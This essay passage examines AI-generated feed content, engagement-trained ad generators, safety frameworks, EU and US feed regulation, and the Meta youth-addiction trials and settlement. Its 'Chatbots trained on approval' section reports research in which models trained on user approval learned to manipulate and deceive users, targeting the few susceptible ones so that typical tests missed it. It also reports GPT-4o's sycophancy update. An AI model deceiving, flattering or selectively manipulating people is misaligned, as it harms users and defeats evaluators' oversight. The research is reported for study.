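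Apple's and Google's built-in limits are also easy to override when people are tempted. Some participants in the 2020 experiment instead had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. If the urge to keep scrolling fades quickly, a two-minute wait may be enough for people to decide whether they really want more. But a limit that one person sets doesn't reduce their fear of missing out, because their friends are still online.

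## Feeds of AI-generated content

A recommender can only choose among items that exist. If someone would love a video in Welsh about restoring 1970s motorcycles and nobody has posted one, even a perfect ranking model can offer only the nearest substitute. AI that makes text, images and video could remove this limit. The eighth premise in the argument for concern is that AI-generated content therefore widens the reach of recommenders.

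AI-made items reach people in three ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides what to make | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| People post AI-made items and the recommender ranks them | The person posting | AI video on YouTube and TikTok |
| The platform supplies the generator | The person using it | Vibes, Sora, Muse Image |
| The platform trains the generator on engagement | Mostly the generator | Ad text on Facebook, video ads on Kuaishou |

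When people decide what to make, engagement affects AI-generated content only through their choices, but the effect can still be strong. For example, a channel owner might post fifty AI-made videos, see which one spreads, and make fifty more like it. The owner is then optimizing for engagement by hand. Training the generator on engagement automates this process, and the generator can learn from far more items than one person could follow.

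### What a generator adds to selection

Adding more items would not by itself do much to increase the response of someone with common interests. Suppose again that a recommender's scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.3 with people's real responses. If a generator expanded a pool from 10 million posts to 10 billion, with the same average quality, the real response to the top-ranked post would rise only from about 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations above average.

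The gain is larger on subjects people have posted little about. The best of 20 posts on an obscure subject scores about 1.9 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2, so the real response would rise from about 0.6 to 1.0. On these assumptions, adding 980 generated posts raises the motorcycle enthusiast's response more than adding nearly 10 billion raises a football fan's.

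A generator can learn which features raise an item's score from the ranking model and make only items that have them. But the ranking model learned from things people had posted, so its score for an item unlike any of them may be badly wrong. A generator that searches for high scores will tend to find items whose scores are too high.

### Sora and Vibes

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, a social network app built around AI-generated video. People used it to make short videos, put themselves into them and share them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

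Interest in OpenAI's Sora video app faded within months. New downloads fell 32% in December, according to data cited in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), and 45% in January, according to Axios. ContentGrip's *OpenAI shuts down Sora app after six months* puts monthly downloads at 3.33 million in November and 1.13 million in February. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. It also removed video generation from ChatGPT, according to Fudan University.

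Sora's downloads overstate how many people kept using it. Fudan cites a Sensor Tower estimate of more than 8 million downloads in the last quarter of 2025, but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that. It also puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day, which is $2 per user with half a million users. Meta's advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 works out to about 18 cents per user per day, so ads that earned as much per user as Meta's would not have covered Sora's losses.

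Sora's shutdown is weaker evidence about what people want to watch, because OpenAI needed the computing power for other work. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) also notes that the app had alarmed Hollywood. *Why Sora failed* (2026), by the investment research firm Sacra, argues that people were watching AI videos all along, but on Instagram and TikTok. If so, the failure was limited to an app that showed only AI videos.

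Meta's Vibes, a feed of AI-generated short videos, also appeared in September 2025, inside the Meta AI app. *Meta AI's app downloads and daily users spiked after launch of 'Vibes'* (Perez, 2025) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the app's daily users rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in four weeks. That count includes people who opened the app only to use the assistant. In October, Meta (2025) told investors that retention was "looking good so far". Meta also said that people were creating more than ten times as much media in the app as before, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*. The increase shows that people enjoyed making media, but it doesn't measure whether they wanted to watch it.

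Vibes later got its own app. In late July 2026, AppGoblin's *Vibes* estimated that the Android version had 1.4 million installs and about a tenth as many monthly users (136,000). The estimate excludes iPhone users and people who watch Vibes inside Meta AI. Even if the true audience were a hundred times larger, it would be 13.6 million people a month, compared with Instagram's 2 billion a day.

### Generated items on established platforms

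In July 2026, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's new models, Muse Image and Muse Video, would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and from creators people don't follow. He said this would make Meta's services "a lot more useful and engaging". He did not mention Vibes, and his list of the models Meta had shipped in the previous month included Muse Image but not Muse Video.

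When Muse Image launched on July 7, people could type the name of any public Instagram account and have the model use that account's photos in a new image. *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, describes widespread criticism from users and from organizations including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, conceding that it had "missed the mark" (Meta, 2026). It kept the rest of Muse Image, which still edits photos and powers creative tools on Instagram and WhatsApp. These tools help people make posts, which is quite different from a feed that generates its own.

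YouTube and TikTok mostly regulate what people upload. Since 2024 YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic video made or altered with AI, and in July 2025 it clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn money through its partner program. TikTok also requires a label on realistic AI-made scenes. In November 2025 it said it had labeled 1.3 billion AI-made videos, and announced a slider that people can use to ask for fewer of them. None of these rules bans AI video. YouTube's rule on earnings may matter most, because it removes a reason to flood the site with mass-produced videos, even if the recommender would spread them.

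### Ad text trained on clicks

Generative models trained on engagement first spread in advertising, where companies already pay for clicks and can easily count them. The idea is older than ChatGPT. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes reinforcement learning as a widely used way to make ad text more effective.

The largest published trial is Meta's. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's own text. Meta trained it in three steps:

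1. Advertisers had often run several versions of an ad with the same picture and audience but different text. Meta paired these versions and marked the one with the higher click rate as better.
2. It trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two texts would do better.
3. It had the language model write ads, and adjusted it toward those with the highest overall score.

The score was

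score = predicted appeal − β × (distance from the original model) − α × length

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The distance penalty keeps the model from straying into strange text that the reward model might overrate. Meta added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024, with 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 ad versions. Advertisers given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those given an earlier model, which Meta had trained to imitate good ads. That is about 33 clicks per 1,000 views instead of 31. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true effect could be much smaller.

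Some of the gain may also come from selection. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Meta's system favors whichever version performs best. Having more versions to choose from would raise the click rate even if the average text were no better.

Both groups had an AI writer, so the trial measures what training on clicks adds, not whether AI writes better ads than people. Chen, Ren and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, warn in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) that a language model's ads do not reliably get more clicks than human ones. To address this, they trained on live click data, giving more weight to comparisons with large and certain differences.

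AdLlama's design was also cautious. It was trained once, on old data, without feedback on how its own ads performed, and advertisers chose which suggestions to run and could edit them. Newer systems link ad generation more closely to performance data. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes using a model of past experiments to guide a generator, then comparing the best candidates in a new live test. In July 2026 Meta announced a tool that helps advertisers use performance data to make their next ad, and said that more than 9 million small businesses used at least one of its AI tools for making ads.

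### Video ads made for inferred interests

Kuaishou has gone furthest toward generating the content that a recommender would otherwise have to find. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company runs in its advertising business, on a platform with more than 400 million daily users.

The recommender first predicts a code for the video a person would like next, with one part for its content and another for its style. A language model then turns the code into instructions for each shot, together with facts about the product, whereas ordinarily the recommender would look up the existing video with the closest code. Another model plans the pictures, sound and effects, and uses video generators to produce them. In one example, the system inferred that a woman aged 25 to 34 was interested in baby care, household goods and bargains, and made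 an ad to match.

Kuaishou trains the system with this reward:

reward = user feedback − λ₁ × (shortfall in matching the person's interests) − λ₂ × (shortfall in quality)

The user feedback term in the reward combines real clicks, likes and purchases with a ranking model's predictions of them. The penalty weights (λs) adjust during training to enforce two minimum standards. Once a video ad meets both, the penalties vanish, and only more engagement can raise its reward. The formula does not measure whether the viewer is glad to have seen the ad.

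In live tests, advertising revenue rose 1.87% over Kuaishou's previous recommender. Cheng and colleagues attribute this gain to generated video, but their own results suggest that only about half of it came from there. The new codes alone, used to choose among existing videos, raised revenue by 0.902%. Generation therefore added

1.0187 / 1.00902 − 1 ≈ 0.96%

They don't report a margin of error or how long the test ran. A 1% increase is worth a lot to a company of Kuaishou's size, but other companies get about as much from a good upgrade to ranking. The increase is also in revenue, which could rise without anyone spending more time in the app.

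### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot replies are also AI-generated content, each made for one person, and text is cheap enough to generate billions of times a day. People spend far less time with chatbots than with feeds, but chatbots provide the clearest evidence of what can happen when a generative model learns from people's reactions to its output.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with almost everyone else, so tests on typical users would have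 shown little wrong. Safety training and filters sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

As in the simulations of recommenders, the researchers had built in the weakness that the model exploited. A recommender that learned to exploit such a weakness would need a suitable existing post for each susceptible person, whereas a chatbot can write one.

A milder problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive plans, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch,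 some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI went ahead.

There is no sign that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users. The episode matters because a thumbs-up is a deliberate judgment, more like Kuaishou's "satisfied" button than watch time. Asking people what they think of an item is often a better guide than tracking how they scroll, but a generator can learn to produce whatever people rate highly.

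### Testing Zuckerberg's forecast

The time it takes to generate video is the most obvious obstacle to personalizing videos for each viewer. Kuaishou's system takes about 180 seconds to make one ad and about a tenth of a second to predict what someone wants, so it makes videos in advance and stores them. When no stored video is suitable, it shows the closest match and queues the missing one to be made.

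If 400 million users each watched 120 videos a day, and every video were made for a single viewing, Kuaishou would need 48 billion videos a day. One copy of the system, making one video at a time, could produce 480 a day, so this would take 100 million copies. If 10,000 people shared each video, 10,000 copies would be enough, but a video that suits 10,000 people is not very personal, and human creators already make plenty of those. Costs will fall, and images and text are much cheaper to generate than video, so personalized pictures and captions should become common well before personalized films.

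Audiences' distaste for AI content is harder to assess. TikTok probably built its slider because some users wanted less of it, but people who complain about AI videos may still watch them to the end. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline asked people to rate advertising and campaign messages by professionals and by GPT-4. People who didn't know the source preferred the AI's work. Disclosing the source narrowed the gap, mostly by raising ratings of the human work. This suggests that labels will protect human creators somewhat, though survey ratings may not predict what people watch in a feed.

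AI-generated content cannot replace posts whose appeal depends on a real person or event, such as a picture of a friend's baby or footage of a goal scored that afternoon. In July 2026, more than half of the recommended posts in Instagram's main feed were less than a day old. Not all of those posts were about current events, but the figure suggests that much of a feed's appeal may depend on people reporting what they are doing now. Generated items are more likely to succeed where viewers don't care who made the content, as with relaxing loops, simple animations and most advertising.

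It is still unclear whether AI-generated items hold people's attention as well as human-made ones. The trials at Meta and Kuaishou measured ad clicks and revenue, and neither directly compared AI-generated content with human-made content. Sora's download figures reflect the entire app, including its invitations, its limits and the absence of users' friends, and not only the appeal of its generated videos. A platform could learn much more by leaving generated items out of some users' feeds for a few months, then comparing those users with others on time spent, return visits and satisfaction.

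The eighth premise is right about what AI generation makes possible, and chatbots already write something new for each person. For video feeds, the premise is still mostly a forecast. The measured gains so far are small, and the two apps built on generated video have done poorly.

Platforms may still have a reason to show generated videos that people like somewhat less. YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos and keeps 45%. A video that YouTube generated itself could earn half as much as a creator's video and still leave the company with more money, as long as generating it cost less than 5% of what the creator's video earned. The incentive is weaker where a platform pays creators little or nothing. Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou each own a leading video generator and a large video platform, as Sacra points out, so they have engagement data to train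 the generator and an audience for its videos.

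## Whether this influence is overlooked

The ninth premise in the argument for concern is that researchers and lawmakers overlook most of this influence. This is largely true of leading AI companies' safety policies, but not of lawmakers, who have spent years addressing social media feeds.

### What frontier safety frameworks cover

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. The versions that four companies published in 2025 treated persuasion in different ways, and none of them covered recommenders:

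| Company | Main risks covered | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Removed as a tracked category |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, automated AI research | Acknowledged, but no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research, loss of control | Threshold for "harmful manipulation" |
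| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Not covered |

OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a risk since 2023. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, and the model later moved opinions by about 10 points in Hackenburg's experiments. When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, it said it would address persuasion through its usage policies, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations through their interactions with the model.

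The frameworks are designed to identify general abilities that could cause sudden, severe harm, which is the main reason they leave out recommenders. X's ranking model can't help anyone make a weapon, because it only predicts how people will respond to posts. The frameworks also rely on testing a model against a threshold, often before release. A feed's effects may build up over years while engineers change the ranking every few weeks, so there is no obvious time to run the test. People who expect far more capable AI within a few years also have reason to work on that first, whatever they think of recommenders.

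These are good reasons for keeping recommenders out of a policy about catastrophes, but they don't show that recommenders have little influence. They are also less convincing for Google and Meta, which own YouTube and Instagram as well as AI labs. Testing a language model before release reveals little about how it will affect people once a company adapts it into a recommender, as X did with Grok-1.

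### What EU law requires

In 2023 the European Parliament voted to classify the recommenders of the largest social media platforms as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The final version of the act left them off the list. But another law, the Digital Services Act, already applied to them, and it has four main requirements for recommenders:

- Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language.
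- Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.
- These large platforms must also assess each year whether their systems, including recommenders, create risks to such things as mental health and public debate. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit.
- They must give data to approved researchers who study the risks.

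In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) objects that current rules mostly address transparency and risk assessment, and don't require platforms to change designs aimed at increasing engagement. The criticism is fair for transparency rules, since a platform can disclose that watch time matters without revealing how much weight it gets, or which test results it uses to decide whether to launch a new version.

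The duty to reduce risks may be stronger than Machidon expected. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalized recommender, and said TikTok might have to change the recommender itself. TikTok can respond before any final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. The Commission opened an investigation of Meta over similar concerns in May 2024.

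### US state laws on feeds for minors

Some US states have gone further than the EU by restricting personalized feeds directly. California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors "addictive" algorithmic feeds, or sending them notifications at certain times, without a parent's verified consent. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that on August 5, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. New York passed a similar law in 2024.

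SB 976 limits personalization, which is only one way a platform can pursue engagement. The law defines an addictive feed mainly by whether it uses information about the user to select posts, so a personalized feed trained on people's answers about satisfaction would face the same restriction as one trained on watch time. A feed that showed every teenager the same most-watched videos would probably not be restricted.

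### The youth trials

Lawsuits have attracted the most public attention. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Ranking is close to publishing because it determines which posts people see, so plaintiffs have had more success when they challenged other design features or the companies' public statements.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman, Kaley, who started using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Fortune (2026), and the court told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos she saw. The jury awarded $6 million in damages. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that the judge, Carolyn Kuhl,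 refused a new trial in June and rejected the companies' Section 230 defense.

A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in March, concluding that the company had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices (University of Sydney, 2026). ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports a penalty of $375 million. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit minors' use to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

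In the largest case, state attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and their complaint did attack ranking. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarizes their claim that Meta's algorithms present posts in an unpredictable sequence, so that teenagers keep scrolling as a gambler keeps playing a slot machine. The states added that this could harm teenagers whatever the posts contained, for example by keeping them up late. Section 230 is less likely to apply if the harm doesn't depend on content.

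The claim that ranking makes rewards unpredictable is weaker than it looks. A system that sorts posts by predicted engagement is designed to put the most engaging ones first rather than scatter them among dull ones. Rewards are still unpredictable because the predictions are poor and the posts vary, but they are also unpredictable in a chronological feed.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Section 230 protected most of the features the states called unfair. The table combines a list in Quartz (2026) with MediaPost's report that she had also found recommendation algorithms protected. The last column gives the terms of the later settlement.

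| Feature | Unfair-design claim | Change for teenagers in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized ranking | Blocked | Option of a chronological feed |
| Infinite scroll and autoplay | Blocked | Prompt with an option to turn autoplay off |
| Notifications | Blocked | Off at night and during school hours |
| Like counts | Blocked | Hidden |
| Appearance filters | Allowed | No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery |
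| Tools for limiting time | Allowed | Two-hour daily limit by default |

Judges disagree about what counts as publishing under Section 230. Gonzalez Rogers treated notifications as protected, whereas Kuhl had ruled in November 2025 that the law might not cover their timing, according to the Cobb County Courier.

Ranking still came into the federal case indirectly. Gonzalez Rogers let the states argue that Meta had failed to warn people about known addiction risks from any feature, including the protected ones. Daily Journal's *Section 230 fight resurfaces at Meta teen addiction trial* (2026) reports that when the trial began in August 2026, she also allowed evidence about protected features if the states used it to challenge Meta's public statements about safety. The jury could therefore have decided whether Meta misled people about its recommender, but not whether optimizing it for engagement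 was unfair.

### What the settlement establishes

Meta settled with 48 states, the District of Columbia and three territories on August 26, in the second week of the trial, before the jury reached a verdict. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, explains that Meta will pay more than $17 billion over ten years if Google and TikTok adopt similar limits and contribute about $5.3 billion each. Otherwise it will pay less than $13 billion. New Mexico already had its own verdict, and Florida refused to join. According to PPC Land, the settlement does not resolve the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

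Meta admitted no wrongdoing, as Jackson (2026) points out in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, and Zuckerberg did not testify. The size of the payment is poor evidence that Meta's products caused the harm. According to a figure Calvert cites, the states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties. A company that thought it had only a 9% chance of losing that much would expect a trial to cost about as much as the settlement. The Los Angeles verdict is better evidence because jurors heard both sides, but it concerns one person and several features, so it can't show how much harm ranking caused.

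The settlement could change how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook more than any experiment has so far. The two-hour limit covers both apps together, and a second default blocks access from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Few people look for such limits, so making them the default addresses that problem.

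Personalized ranking, by contrast, stays on unless a teenager turns it off. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says Meta will show teenagers prompts with clear options for doing so. None of the terms the states announced changes what Meta trains the recommender to maximize, so the recommender can still optimize for engagement within the two hours.

The settlement may have given the states some things they could not have required by law. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked, on free-speech grounds, the part of SB 976 that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Calvert reports that critics of the settlement say several of its terms would be unconstitutional in a statute.

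*For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* (Patton, 2026) reports that Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 included a $9.89 billion charge for the youth cases. That was 15% of the quarter's revenue. Spread over ten years, though, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.7% of Meta's current annual revenue. A ranking improvement that raised revenue by 0.7% would cover the annual payment, so the money alone gives Meta little reason to stop optimizing for engagement.

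### Attention without access

The ninth premise is therefore right that frontier safety frameworks overlook this influence, but lawmakers, courts and the press do not. The premise was never quite right about researchers either, since they have run large experiments on feeds and published hundreds of papers on how to build them. However, outsiders lack the access they need to test how a particular company's recommender affects people.

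Outside researchers can rarely examine the objective a recommender optimizes. Even X, which publishes its weights, keeps its launch criteria private. Researchers can't run the ranking models either, since a model's behavior depends on private data about each user. Only a company can set up a long-run holdout group, and outsiders see the results only if the company chooses to share them. Researchers can use browser extensions and sock puppet accounts to get around some of these limits, but the best access so far, in the 2020 election project, depended on Meta's cooperation.

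EU law is starting to make this influence easier to study. Since October 2025, approved researchers studying risks within the EU have been able to request data that platforms don't make public. Platforms have not always complied with an older duty to share public data. The European Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to this data in October 2025, and fined X €120 million that December, partly for obstructing researchers.

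Even complete logs would not settle the main questions without random assignment, which researchers can't order a platform to carry out.

The settlement creates an opportunity for such a test. Meta will appoint an independent auditor with wide access to information, who will report regularly and can take concerns to the attorneys general. The changes for teenagers are due over four to six months. If Meta gave a random group of teenagers the chronological feed by default and left the rest on the personalized one, the auditor could compare the two groups' sleep, mood and time online. Both groups would have the same time limits and notification rules, so any difference would come from the feed. The announced terms don't require Meta to run this comparison or the auditor to publish its findings.
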